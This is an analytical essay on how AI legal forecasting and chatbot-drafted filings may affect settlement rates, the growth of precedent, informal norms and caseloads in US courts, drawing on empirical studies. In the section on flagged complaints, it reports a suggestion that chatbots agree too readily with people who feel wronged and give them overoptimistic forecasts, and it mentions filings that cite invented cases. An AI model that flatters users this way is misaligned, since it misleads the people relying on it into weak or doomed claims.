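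Forecasting now takes less effort. Josh Blackman, who founded FantasySCOTUS, helped build an algorithm that was about 70 percent accurate around 2016 but needed hours of manual coding. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), he writes that anyone can now ask an AI agent for a far more accurate prediction. The post gives no test results, but the drop in effort matters for the optimists' argument, which depends on ordinary people having forecasts.

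Ordinary people rarely have a case before the Supreme Court. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) studied 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. They used a language model to extract information from each filing and a simpler statistical model to predict whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. Each forecast used only what was in the record at the time, and the test cases were later than the training cases. The statistical model was right for 61 percent of documents, while always guessing "settlement" would have been right for 45 percent. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 percent, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time, but it was that confident for only about one document in 20.

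The strongest predictor was how often plaintiffs had won in the most similar earlier cases. Adding detail about the facts, the judge and the law firms improved the forecasts for fairly clear cases but not for the most uncertain ones. New filings didn't help much either, since among cases of the same length the forecasts were no sharper late in the case than at the start. These results seem to count against Alarie's prediction, but Lera and colleagues can't tell whether the uncertain cases are hard to predict because the law is unsettled or because the record leaves out facts that the parties know, and Alarie could accept the second explanation.

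Filed lawsuits also make the law look less predictable than it is in daily life. Most clear obligations never lead to a lawsuit, so an agent that advises on everyday conduct would face easier questions than these models did. But many routine lawsuits in state courts pit large companies against people without lawyers. Lera and colleagues warn that if forecasts work best for routine claims and mainly the companies use them, the stronger side will gain.

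### When a dispute goes to judgment

Economists have a standard account of how forecasts affect settlement. Let J be the sum at stake. The plaintiff thinks the plaintiff's chance of winning is p, and the defendant thinks it is d. Going to judgment costs the plaintiff c₁ more than settling and the defendant c₂ more. The plaintiff therefore expects to end up with pJ − c₁ from a judgment and won't settle for less. The defendant expects to lose dJ + c₂ and won't pay more. A deal is possible when the plaintiff's minimum is no higher than the defendant's maximum. The case goes to judgment when

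(p − d)J > c₁ + c₂.

The parties litigate when the gap between their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, multiplied by the stake, exceeds what they would jointly save by settling. Suppose the stake is 100,000 and settling would save each side 15,000. If the plaintiff puts the chance at 70 percent and the defendant at 50, the plaintiff wants at least 55,000 and the defendant would pay up to 65,000, so they can settle. If the defendant puts it at 30 percent, the defendant would pay at most 45,000, so they litigate.

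With a joint saving of 30,000, a case goes to judgment when the disagreement, p − d, is above 0.30. If this disagreement is normally distributed across disputes, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.30, about 16 of every 100 disputes go to judgment. If better forecasts halve the standard deviation to 0.15, about 2 do.

AI can also make litigation cheaper, which reduces what the parties save by settling. If the joint saving falls to 3,000 while the standard deviation stays at 0.15, the threshold drops to 0.03 and about 42 of every 100 disputes go to judgment. To bring that back to 2 of every 100, the standard deviation must fall to 0.015, so that the two sides' estimates typically differ by only a percentage point or two. Because better forecasts reduce trials and cheaper litigation increases them, the net effect is an empirical question. The calculation also assumes a fixed number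 of disputes, but cheaper drafting might increase that number and better compliance might reduce it.

### Forecasts in a labour court

The assumption that disagreement centres on zero often fails because litigants are too optimistic. At the Mexico City Labor Court, which hears mostly claims by dismissed workers, researchers asked both sides for their chances of winning. The answers added up to almost 150 percent, the researchers report on VoxDev, a site about development economics. In the notation above, p − d averaged close to 0.5.

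If disagreement averages 0.5 and the joint saving is 30,000, about 75 of 100 disputes go to judgment when the standard deviation is 0.30, and about 91 do when it is 0.15. Forecasts that make people's errors more uniform but leave them just as overconfident would therefore increase trials. If the forecasts also halve the average disagreement, the number falls to about 37.

*Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) tested whether forecasts help in the same court. The "agents" in the title are human lawyers. The court was receiving more than 35,000 cases a year and resolving fewer than 30,000. The researchers trained statistical models on 5,000 concluded cases and gave the parties in randomly chosen disputes a personalized prediction of the outcome. The predictions roughly doubled settlement rates. The effect persisted for at least 42 months, which suggests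 the forecasts led to settlements that would not otherwise have happened. The typical worker also ended up better off.

But the forecasts worked only when the worker was there to receive them, apparently because the lawyers didn't pass them on. Private lawyers in this court charge a fee for filing, so they can profit even from hopeless claims. In a later phase, the researchers gave predictions to dismissed workers who hadn't yet hired a lawyer, and more of them settled before suing.

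This is strong evidence that forecasts can settle real disputes, but the people who received the forecasts decided for themselves, and none of the parties had an AI agent acting for them. An agent that reports directly to its owner could remove the problem with the lawyers, unless its developer earns money from each claim filed. The researchers also gave both sides information from the same source, whereas rival agents might produce different forecasts, and each side might show the other only those that favour it.

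Niblett (2025), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, likewise expects predictive tools to lower costs and increase settlement. Stiglitz cites an experiment by Benjamin Chen and Niblett in which forecasts of legal outcomes brought people's beliefs closer together. Some judges welcome more settlement. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., began announcing earlier which judges would hear a case, and one of its judges said the court was happy if this led some parties to settle and reduced its caseload.

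The condition for trial does not require the forecasts to be accurate. Two parties who share a wrong forecast will settle as readily as two who share a correct one, but for the wrong amount. Fewer trials are therefore evidence that people agree about how the court would rule, though they might all be mistaken.

### The cases that judges see

The same logic affects which disputes leave a record for models to learn from. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that judged cases are an unrepresentative sample of disputes. Suppose a court rules for the plaintiff whenever the evidence is stronger than some standard, and each side estimates its strength with a small error. If the evidence is far above or far below the standard, both sides can tell who would win, and they settle. Near the standard, small errors can leave both sides confident of winning, so they go to trial. Judged cases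 therefore cluster around the standard, and plaintiffs win about half of them whether the standard is strict or lenient. The one-half figure depends on further conditions, such as good estimates and equal stakes.

Stiglitz's forecasts for the Supreme Court mostly fit this theory. Few cases looked hopeless for either side, and the average predicted chance of reversal was 65 percent. The average was probably above half because the justices choose their own cases and tend to pick rulings they want to overturn.

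The pattern is messier in ordinary courts. Lera and colleagues found that about a quarter of the most predictable documents came from settled cases, compared with more than half of those with low to moderate uncertainty and about a third of the least predictable. Part of this pattern comes from how they measured uncertainty. But many clear cases probably end in judgment because nobody contests them, for example when a debtor never responds. The record of judgments would then include closely contested and uncontested cases but relatively few disputes in between.

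Suppose that 800 of 1,000 disputes are strong claims, which the plaintiff would win 90 percent of the time, and the other 200 are toss-ups. If 2 percent of the strong claims and 40 percent of the toss-ups go to judgment, the court decides 96 cases and plaintiffs win about 57 percent of them. If all 1,000 had gone to judgment, plaintiffs would have won 82 percent. A model that can tell strong claims from toss-ups would still forecast both correctly, but one that can't would give every plaintiff a 57 percent chance, which is far too low for most of them.

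Adding settled cases to the training data doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to decide how to label them. *ClassActionPrediction* (2022), which introduced a set of US class actions for testing such models, counts settled cases, nearly half of its data, as wins for the plaintiff. Lera and colleagues treat settlement as a separate outcome, but count it as a loss when the docket shows only a dismissal. The same private settlement could therefore train one model to predict that such claims succeed and another to predict that they fail.

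If both sides in the example trusted the forecast of 57 percent, claimants with strong cases would settle for too little. Lower settlements might also encourage more of the conduct that led to the claims. Retraining the model would not correct the error, because the claims it undervalues would rarely reach a judge.

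## The view that prediction freezes the rules

Forecasting tools might keep new kinds of legal claim out of court altogether, because these claims lack the record that even an undervalued familiar claim has. The legal scholar Charlotte Alexander makes this argument in *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, assuming that the tools work as intended. They find patterns in past outcomes and reproduce them as forecasts. If lawyers choose clients by these forecasts, courts mostly receive the kinds of dispute that have succeeded before, and judges get fewer chances to change the law.

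Her main example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, a 2005 California Supreme Court case. Emily B. had conceived twins by artificial insemination during her relationship with Elisa B., and after they separated she sought child support from Elisa. This was the first such case in California, and the governing statute used the words "mother" and "father". The judges reasoned by analogy from earlier cases about non-biological fathers, non-biological mothers, a child with three potential parents, and a woman who had raised her half-brother as her son. They used these cases to create a new rule that required Elisa to pay.

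Alexander thinks that if Emily had first gone to a lawyer with a forecasting tool, the tool would probably have given her claim a very low score. The lawyer might have sent her away, and California would have had to wait for its new rule. Part of this reasoning is out of date, because Alexander doubted that machine learning could make so many analogical jumps, and today's language models can construct arguments of this kind. But an agent could find the winning argument and still correctly report that such arguments usually fail.

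### Why accurate forecasts might shut out new claims

Suppose a lawyer would receive a third of a 90,000 award for winning a case, and taking it to judgment costs the lawyer 12,000. The lawyer makes money on average only if the chance of winning is above 40 percent. A new kind of claim has a 20 percent chance of winning, so the lawyer would lose money on average by taking it.

If lawyers without a tool make independent estimates of the chance of winning, normally distributed around 20 percent with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 9 percent of them will put it above 40 percent. A client who asks ten lawyers then has a better than 60 percent chance of finding one who accepts. That lawyer will usually lose money, but one time in five the court makes new law. If a tool cuts the standard deviation to 5 points, the client has almost no chance of finding a lawyer who accepts.

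The figures are invented, but they illustrate why Alexander calls noise a useful feature of the common law, which judges develop case by case. She fears a "super stare decisis", an exaggerated version of the principle that courts follow precedent.

The lawyer's calculation also leaves out the ruling's benefits to other people. Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, point out that people who bring an important case get no royalty when later courts rely on it, unlike a composer whose song is played on the radio. A claim can therefore be worth bringing for society but not for the lawyer, and overconfident lawyers have presumably brought some of these claims anyway.

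Alexander has evidence that pessimism among lawyers can shut out a whole type of claim. In research from 2014 and 2015, she, Zev Eigen and Camille Gear Rich found that employment lawyers thought discrimination claims were unlikely to succeed and were taking claims for unpaid wages instead, which are easier to prove. Even people with good discrimination claims couldn't find a lawyer. These lawyers relied on intuition because forecasting tools were not yet widely available, so the research doesn't show how much AI would add to this effect. Alexander knew of no later study of how the tools affect lawyers' choice of clients.

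Prediction might even help the rules change. Alexander suggests that lawyers could use safe cases to pay for risky ones, or use prediction tools to find claims that others have overlooked. In the early 2000s, a Florida injury lawyer named Gregg Shavitz discovered by accident that some clients had claims for unpaid wages, and he built one of the country's busiest practices in that field. A good tool might make such discoveries routine. Some lawyers also bring cases to change the law, and they might accept a low chance of winning. Alexander proposes that government agencies watch which claims private lawyers abandon and take on some of them.

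An autonomous agent that handles its owner's disputes could screen out claims more strictly than a lawyer does. Emily B. could have asked for a second opinion, but an agent told to avoid wasting money might drop a claim before its owner knew it existed.

David Freeman Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach, whose 2020 article Alexander quotes, warn that prediction risks "draining the law of its capacity to adapt to new developments". For example, sexual harassment law began when Catharine MacKinnon argued that an existing statute against job discrimination covered harassment, and courts came to agree. Engstrom and Gelbach add that law helps to manage social conflict partly because people argue in public about how to apply shared values. They think that if this reasoning moves to server farms, the legal system loses legitimacy even when every forecast is right.

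They associate these tools with fields that have plenty of data, repetitive conduct and stable rules. That should limit the damage at first, because rules in such fields rarely change. But Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, note that overloaded courts might also be tempted to use predictions to decide which cases to hear first. Even after being filed, new claims with low scores could then wait longest.

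### A biased sample of disputes

Economists worried about the supply of cases long before AI. In *Bias in the Evolution of Legal Rules* (1992), Gillian Hadfield considered how judges get the information they need to improve a rule, which comes from litigants. She observes, in a passage quoted in Barzel's *Dispute and Its Resolution* (2000), that courts hear only from people who chose activities that an existing rule clearly covers. The rules themselves therefore affect what judges can learn. As the economist Rubin summarises it, judges can't move the law towards efficiency even if they want to.

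Suppose courts hold farmers liable for spraying crops from drones, because the spray drifts onto neighbouring land. Farmers stop doing it. Ten years later, drones are precise enough to be safe, but no farmer sprays with them, so no judge hears evidence of this. Hadfield's bias arises when people decide what to do, before there is a dispute that might settle, which was Priest and Klein's concern.

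Parameswaran (2018) formally modelled a similar idea in *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law*. One court deals with a series of identical firms whose production harms their neighbours. The court doesn't know how serious the harm is, but it can learn from the cases it hears. At any time, the law classifies some levels of output as reasonable and others as unreasonable, and leaves the rest undecided. When a firm chooses an undecided level, the court examines the evidence and extends the rule.

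A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the process can stop too early. Courts have held that a factory may run for 40 hours a week, and that running for more than 80 is unreasonable. The right limit is 70, but nobody knows this, and firms consider every limit between 40 and 80 equally likely. A firm that exceeds the limit pays damages of 1,600. It earns 60 from the first hour beyond 40, and 1 less from each further hour than from the one before.

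Each extra hour adds 40 to the firm's expected damages (1,600 divided by the 40 doubtful hours). The firm therefore expands to about 60 hours, where another hour would earn only 40. The neighbours sue, and the court rules that 60 hours is reasonable. For the next firm, only 20 hours are in doubt. Each extra hour now adds 80 to expected damages and earns less than 40, so the firm stays at 60. Nobody sues, so the court never learns that 70 hours would have been acceptable.

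In Parameswaran's general result, too, the law settles because firms lose their incentive to make legally controversial choices. The settled law is still partly uncertain and might be inefficient. The court could approve 75 hours at once in a broader opinion, but it would be guessing, in this case wrongly. Parameswaran's model doesn't include AI, but if AI agents advised every firm to avoid anything that no court had approved, the law in this example would settle at 40 hours without any cases.

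Other models give more hopeful results. In Cameron and Kornhauser (2023), *Learning the Law Together*, judges also learn from one case at a time, but the law eventually converges to the best rule. It converges faster if litigants adjust their behaviour to past rulings, because more cases then bring new information. The two models suggest that whether the law keeps improving depends largely on whether people respond to a ruling by exploring the area still in doubt or by avoiding it. Cautious agents would make avoidance more common.

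Barzel agrees with Hadfield that judges see a biased sample, but regards the selection as a strength of contract law. People litigate when the law is unclear and a lot of money depends on it, so courts hear the questions that most need an answer. The first ruling then resolves the same question for everyone else. This argument is convincing for gaps in the law, but less so for a rule that is clear and bad, because, on Barzel's own account, people who can predict the ruling have nothing to litigate. Parties to a contract can often write terms to get around a bad rule, which Emily B. could not do.

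In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer tracked 465 state appeal court decisions between 1970 and 2005 that applied the economic loss rule to construction disputes. The rule limits negligence claims for purely financial harm. The law did not settle into a stable form, and it developed differently in different states. Human litigants and judges kept this rule changing before AI, so any freezing would be a break with the past, at least in this field.

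### Precedent as a stock that wears out

A fall in new rulings would matter less if old ones stayed useful forever. Landes and Posner treat precedents as a stock of capital, like a firm's machines, that provides information about what the law penalises. The stock loses value as circumstances change. For example, a ruling about a collision between horse-drawn wagons became less useful once people drove cars. If L is the stock, I is the number of new rulings in a year and δ is the share of value that old rulings lose each year, then

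L(this year) = I(last year) + (1 − δ) × L(last year).

The stock stays constant when new rulings replace the value lost, which happens when L = I/δ. If precedents lose 5 percent of their value a year, 16 new rulings a year sustain a stock of 320, and 2 a year sustain a stock of 40. If the number of new rulings suddenly drops from 16 to 2 a year, the stock declines slowly, to about 208 after ten years and 140 after twenty. People could therefore rely on old rulings for a long time before anyone noticed a shortage.

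Five percent is a realistic figure for American federal courts in the 1970s. Landes and Posner recorded the age of the decisions that judges cited in 658 appeal rulings from 1974 and 1975, along with smaller samples from 1960 and from the Supreme Court. For each past year, they divided the number of citations to that year's decisions by the number of opinions courts issued that year. The faster this ratio fell with age, the faster the precedents were losing value.

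Most of the estimated losses in precedents' value were between 2 and 7 percent a year. Civil rights precedents from courts below the Supreme Court lost about a third of their value each year, though this estimate comes from only 43 appeal rulings.

Citation counts don't capture the influence of a ruling so clear that nobody litigates the point again, because judges never have reason to cite it. Landes and Posner call such a ruling a superprecedent and think it is rare. AI agents might make superprecedents common by applying each ruling to thousands of disputes that then never reach a judge. A court that issues 2 rulings a year instead of 16 might therefore be giving people less guidance, or it might already have answered most of their questions. The number of rulings matters less than whether people bring new cases when the old answers go out of date.

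Landes and Posner give a reason to expect that courts will keep producing new precedents, which is the main reply to the freezing argument. As precedents age, parties find it harder to foresee a ruling, so more of them disagree and go to court. Their lawsuits produce new precedents until rulings are easier to predict again. A new statute has the same effect, because at first nobody knows how judges will read it.

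The data give this some support. Landes and Posner compared 21 combinations of court and field of law, and found that where precedents lost value 10 percent faster, the number of new rulings relative to the stock of precedents was about 7 percent higher. They describe this finding as preliminary.

In *The Un-Modeled World*, Fagan (2022) gives a related reply based on the limits of machine learning. A model can learn only when a pattern exists and recurs in similar circumstances, but people keep inventing things, so circumstances change. Fagan's example is that Ke Jie, a leading Go player, could beat the program AlphaGo by changing the rules, at least until it had retrained. On this view, prediction will work well in static areas of law and keep making mistakes in fast-moving ones. Fagan presents this as an untested explanatory scheme. It also omits the step of someone contesting a mistaken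 forecast, without which the forecast produces no new ruling.

### When both sides trust the same old forecast

Landes and Posner's reply assumes that uncertainty leads the two sides to disagree. As precedents age, the sides' estimates diverge because human advisers guess differently about what an old ruling now means. Two agents that run on the same model might make the same guess.

Suppose courts last ruled on some type of claim fifteen years ago, when plaintiffs won 70 percent of the time. Conditions have changed, and plaintiffs would now win only 30 percent of the time. If both sides' agents still predict 70 percent, the parties settle for roughly 70 percent of the sum at stake. No judge then rules on the claim, so there is no new decision to correct the outdated forecast.

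A model whose predictions reflect its uncertainty doesn't solve this. It might predict 50 percent because its data are old, but as long as both sides receive the same number, they still have no reason to go to trial. In the earlier settlement example, a shared model that cut the standard deviation of the parties' disagreement from 0.30 to 0.10 would reduce trials from 16 in 100 disputes to about 1 in 700, however uncertain the model was.

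Each side would still know facts that the other doesn't, so some disputes would go to trial. But Landes and Posner note that a trial caused only by disagreement about the facts adds little to precedent, because it doesn't clarify a rule. Courts could therefore keep hearing factual disputes without the rules changing.

The reply works better if the parties' agents make different predictions, or if one party wants a ruling for its own sake, as companies and regulators that expect many similar disputes often do. *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants* (Parameswaran and Samuel, 2025) presents a model in which clearer law typically benefits defendants, so plaintiffs have a reason to settle or abandon claims even when litigation costs nothing. Defendants who think about the long run may create test cases. A company whose agents handle thousands of disputes could instruct them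 to look for a good test case. That would let the rule change again, but in a case and at a time the company chose.

### Norms that nobody tests

Informal norms might freeze more easily, because nobody has to file a case for them to continue. A norm often lapses when a few people break it and nothing happens. If agents never break a doubtful norm, they produce no evidence that it has lapsed.

For example, firms in some trade consider it bad form to approach a competitor's long-standing customers, and they stop dealing with anyone who does. Most managers no longer care, but nobody has said so. Suppose observers think there is an 80 percent chance that the norm still holds, and that if it does, a breach draws a visible reaction 30 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, five breaches without a reaction lower that estimate to 40 percent, and ten lower it to 10 percent. If agents arrange all the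 sales calls and avoid any that might breach the norm, no breaches occur and the estimate stays at 80 percent indefinitely. It might even rise if later models treat this compliance as evidence that the norm is strong.

A single agent has little reason to find out, because its owner would suffer the consequences of a mistake while the whole trade learned from the result. The same problem arises with new legal claims, where the lawyer pays for a precedent that others use.

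People can also learn about norms by talking. A manager might joke about the old custom at a trade fair, or an agent could ask the other firm whether it would mind. Where people still do much of the work, some will break the norm by accident. For a norm to freeze in this way, agents would have to handle most of the activity it covers and avoid both asking about the norm and testing it. This argument is based on how norms work, not on experiments with AI agents.

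### Feedback between people and chatbots

Research on beliefs comes closest to testing the mechanism. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) examines whether people and chatbots could entrench each other's opinions. Its mathematical model has one AI adviser and a group of people trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes independent, noisy measurements. The AI learns from what people believe and tells everyone its conclusion, which they combine with their own measurements as if it were independent evidence. But the conclusion already reflects their earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their updated beliefs, and the next round adds more double counting.

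Suppose there are n people, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of a, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of b, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If nab is at most 1, everyone eventually converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the probability of reaching the truth is zero, and in the numerical simulations the group became confident of a false value. With 100 people, nab exceeds 1 when both weights are slightly above 0.1. Large groups can still reach the truth, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

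New measurements keep arriving, but above the threshold they can't outweigh the model's own predictions coming back to it as data. A legal model that learns from settlements could have the same problem if its forecasts determined the amounts. Each settlement would then seem to confirm the forecast. Courts have some protection, because a ruling by the highest court binds the lower ones however many settlements conflict with it. Developers could also give rulings more weight than settlements.

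Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people and an adviser. The topics were four opinions from a debating forum on Reddit, such as whether population decline will benefit future generations. In each round, the adviser read everyone's views and announced a summary, and the simulated people then revised their opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average started close to the middle and ended at around 0.9. Some convergence is unsurprising, because the simulated people had instructions to trust the adviser to a set degree and received no new evidence about the topics. The move to the extremes is more interesting, but it may be specific to how such models revise opinions.

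In the third part of the study, Qiu and colleagues analysed about 840,000 real conversations from 167,062 users of a site that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. If new models learn from users and then influence them, diversity should start to fall faster when a new version replaces an old one.

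By their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could study. Over longer periods, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six estimates of the effect of new versions were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why diversity drops after a new version, and they call the evidence preliminary. They suggest randomised experiments as a better test, for example with a browser extension that changes the chatbot's answers for some users. What people discuss with a chatbot is also only a rough guide to what they believe, and an even rougher guide to what a community would punish.

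## The view that cheap legal action overloads institutions

The freezing argument assumes that going to court stays expensive. In the earlier example, a lawyer turned away anyone whose chance of winning was below 40 percent. If AI cuts the cost of bringing a case by three quarters, the cut-off drops to 10 percent. The new kind of claim, with its 20 percent chance, becomes worth taking, and so does every familiar claim with a chance between 10 and 40 percent. The overload view holds that courts will receive far more of these claims than their judges can handle.

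AI could increase filings by making documents cheaper to draft, by giving people better forecasts of which claims are worth filing, and by filing claims autonomously. The first two should affect success rates differently. Suppose 1,000 people each have a grievance worth 5,000, with chances of winning spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and suing costs 1,500. If they know their chances, the 700 people with a chance above 30 percent sue, and 65 percent of them win. If chatbots cut the cost of suing to 500, the number who sue rises to 900, but only 55 percent of them win.

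Better forecasts raise the success rate of lawsuits, but they can increase or reduce the number filed, depending on what people expected before. If all 1,000 potential claimants wrongly assumed a 25 percent chance of winning, none would pay 1,500 to sue, and accurate forecasts would lead the 700 with the strongest claims to file. If they all assumed 50 percent, all 1,000 would sue, and accurate forecasts would deter the 300 with the weakest claims. In the Mexico City labour court, forecasts led more dismissed workers to settle before suing.

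Agents that file by themselves would also spare their owners from deciding whether to file, so they might pursue grievances too small for a person to bother with. The data on court filings mainly concern cheaper drafting. They cover people who chose to sue, often with a chatbot's help, and don't record whether a forecast persuaded them to.

### More people in court without lawyers

The largest body of evidence comes from the US federal courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) used records of more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. They matched these cases to 46 million entries from court dockets, the running lists of filings and orders in each case. For about twenty years, self-represented (pro se) litigants were involved in roughly 11 percent of cases. That share rose soon after capable chatbots became available.

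| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Cases with lawyers on both sides did not become less common, so there is no sign that many people dismissed their lawyers. The increase in self-representation came almost entirely from plaintiffs. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, which makes a purely local explanation unlikely.

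The cases also involve more paperwork. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3, so most of the increase came from the larger number of cases.

Shah and Levy argue that the pattern across types of case points to AI. They classed types of case as "simple" or "complex" by how often people had represented themselves before 2022. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group, which includes civil rights and foreclosure, and barely moved in the complex group, which includes patents. This is weak evidence of a difference, because a group that starts with a higher share gains more percentage points even if self-represented cases grow at the same rate in both. Dividing the growth in entries per court by the growth in entries per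 case implies that self-represented cases rose by about 88 percent in the simple group and 80 percent in the complex one. The groups differ more clearly in paperwork, with entries per case rising by 48 percent in simple cases and hardly at all in complex ones.

The courts didn't visibly slow down despite the extra work. About the same share of self-represented cases ended within 180 days as in 2015–2019. Of the cases that ended in that time, judges dismissed 63 percent, compared with 60 percent before AI. Settlements rose from 20 to 23 percent, outright losses fell from 19 to 13 percent, and wins stayed below 1 percent. These outcomes give little evidence that people had become much better at choosing which claims to file.

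Shah and Levy argue that the rise is hard to explain without AI, given how stable the numbers had been. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparable group of courts or litigants without them.

### Signs of AI in the complaints

To look for AI more directly, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. The 2026 figure has a sampling margin of error of about five percentage points.

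The sample includes complaints drafted by lawyers. A response from Georgetown University's law school mistakenly describes the complaints as filings by self-represented people, and Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* presents the results as evidence about such filings. Lawyers' complaints are probably overrepresented, because the sample comes from an archive to which lawyers, journalists and researchers contribute most of the documents. The 18 percent therefore does not measure AI use among self-represented people, whose rate is probably higher.

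Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked only at self-represented plaintiffs. Across about 2.8 million federal civil filings, their share rose from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 percent afterwards and reached 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Cohen-Sasson then collected 12,842 complaints from two categories with large increases, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. A complaint counted as AI-flagged if it scored high on a combined measure of similar sentence lengths, words that chatbots overuse, and varied vocabulary. Among complaints not written on a standard court form, the flagged share was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before.

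The flagged complaints cited more law but did worse. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of flagged complaints and 53.6 percent of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8 percent compared with 39.0 percent). Plaintiffs won less often in flagged cases (6.4 percent compared with 8.4 percent), but that difference could easily be chance, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear winner.

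These results are compatible with the nearly unchanged outcomes in Shah and Levy's data. About one in six ended cases was flagged, so a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher in that group would raise the overall rate by about one point. The comparison also leaves out pending cases, and quick dismissals show up first in recent data.

Cohen-Sasson offers three explanations for the worse results. Chatbots may add citations without adding the specific facts that federal judges require. Cheaper drafting may bring in weaker claims. Or chatbots may agree too readily with people who believe they have been wronged, in effect giving them an overoptimistic forecast. The study can't separate these explanations, but it does make it less likely that a few habitual litigants account for the flagged complaints. In 79.4 percent of flagged cases, the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared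 with 70.2 percent of the others.

Most American lawsuits are in state courts, where fees are often lower and the rules simpler. *Detection Objection*, a Stanford study, examined complaints from four of these courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. Law360 Pulse's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts* reports separate estimates for that county of 72 percent for self-represented plaintiffs and 34 percent for lawyers. The study also found signs of AI in more than a third of San Francisco's complaints. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* notes that these figures exclude debt collection.

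The Stanford team found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. They calibrated the detectors with filings that cited invented cases, which were almost certainly written with a chatbot's help. They then estimated how many new complaints resembled these filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT. This method probably misses careful users of AI, whose writing may look different. It also can't show whether people would have sued without AI, because it only measures how they draft complaints.

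### Vermont and the fast court

The closest real example of many people acting on one forecast about an institution comes from the federal court in Vermont, which has two judgeships. Self-represented people brought between 43 and 51 cases a year there from fiscal 2019 to 2022. Shah and Levy report that the number then rose to 307 in 2023 and 1,121 in 2024, before falling slightly to 1,018 in 2025.

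Nearly all the new cases were about delays at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles applications such as those for green cards. The applicants asked a judge to order the agency to decide. In 2023, online communities began sharing instructions for suing in Vermont, which had a fast court and rules that allowed these suits. A Reddit guide from December 2024 recommended drafting the papers with Microsoft Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check them. It appeared after the busiest year, so it can't have started the surge.

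AI wasn't the only cause, because suits over immigration delays were already increasing before ChatGPT's release. They rose from 387 nationwide in July 2021 to 647 in May 2022, according to TRAC (2022), a research organisation that analyses government records. But applicants elsewhere didn't turn to self-representation in the same way. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share of immigration cases fell nationally by 3.7 percentage points after the release.

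Vermont's court remained quick throughout its busiest period, so the forecast doesn't seem to have defeated itself the way a forecast of light traffic does when drivers crowd onto the recommended road. In 2024, near the peak, the court closed 1,384 civil cases in a median of 2.4 months, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. In the year to September 2025, it closed 1,324 in a median of 2.5 months, according to the same series. The national median for calendar 2025 was 7.0 months, according to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile*. Vermont's court may have been even faster before the surge.

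The likely reason is that these cases required little work from the judges. About three quarters of the cases closed in the year to September 2025 ended without any court action, in a median of 2.3 months. Many applicants presumably dropped their suits once the agency had decided their applications. If so, the surge put more pressure on the agency than on the court. If the agency can decide only so many applications a month, suing may move an applicant ahead of those who don't sue, but that advantage disappears if everyone sues.

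The surge has since faded. In the year to June 2026, the Vermont court received 872 civil and criminal filings, 48.9 percent fewer than a year earlier, and closed 924, according to U.S. Courts. Congestion probably doesn't explain the drop, because the court had still been handling cases quickly.

Vermont shows how quickly a shared forecast can concentrate cases in one place. People made that forecast, spread it on forums and decided to sue, while AI helped with the drafting. They were predicting how quickly a court would act, not how a judge would rule. Autonomous agents comparing courts could produce a similar rush without an online community, particularly if many relied on the same data.

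### Is AI really behind the rise?

The most detailed criticism of Shah and Levy's paper is Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. It argues that they attribute a rise to AI despite other plausible causes, and that they blame the wrong people in how they frame it.

According to the response, filings started rising in 2021, well before ChatGPT. In Shah and Levy's case-level data, which give somewhat higher shares than the official table, the self-represented share rose from 12.5 percent in 2021 to 14.1 percent in 2022. But it had also been 14.1 percent in 2019, so this looks like a recovery from the pandemic. The share then climbed to 19.9 percent by 2025. Cohen-Sasson estimated the trend before ChatGPT at less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, compared with about three points a year afterwards, so an earlier trend can't explain most of the later rise.

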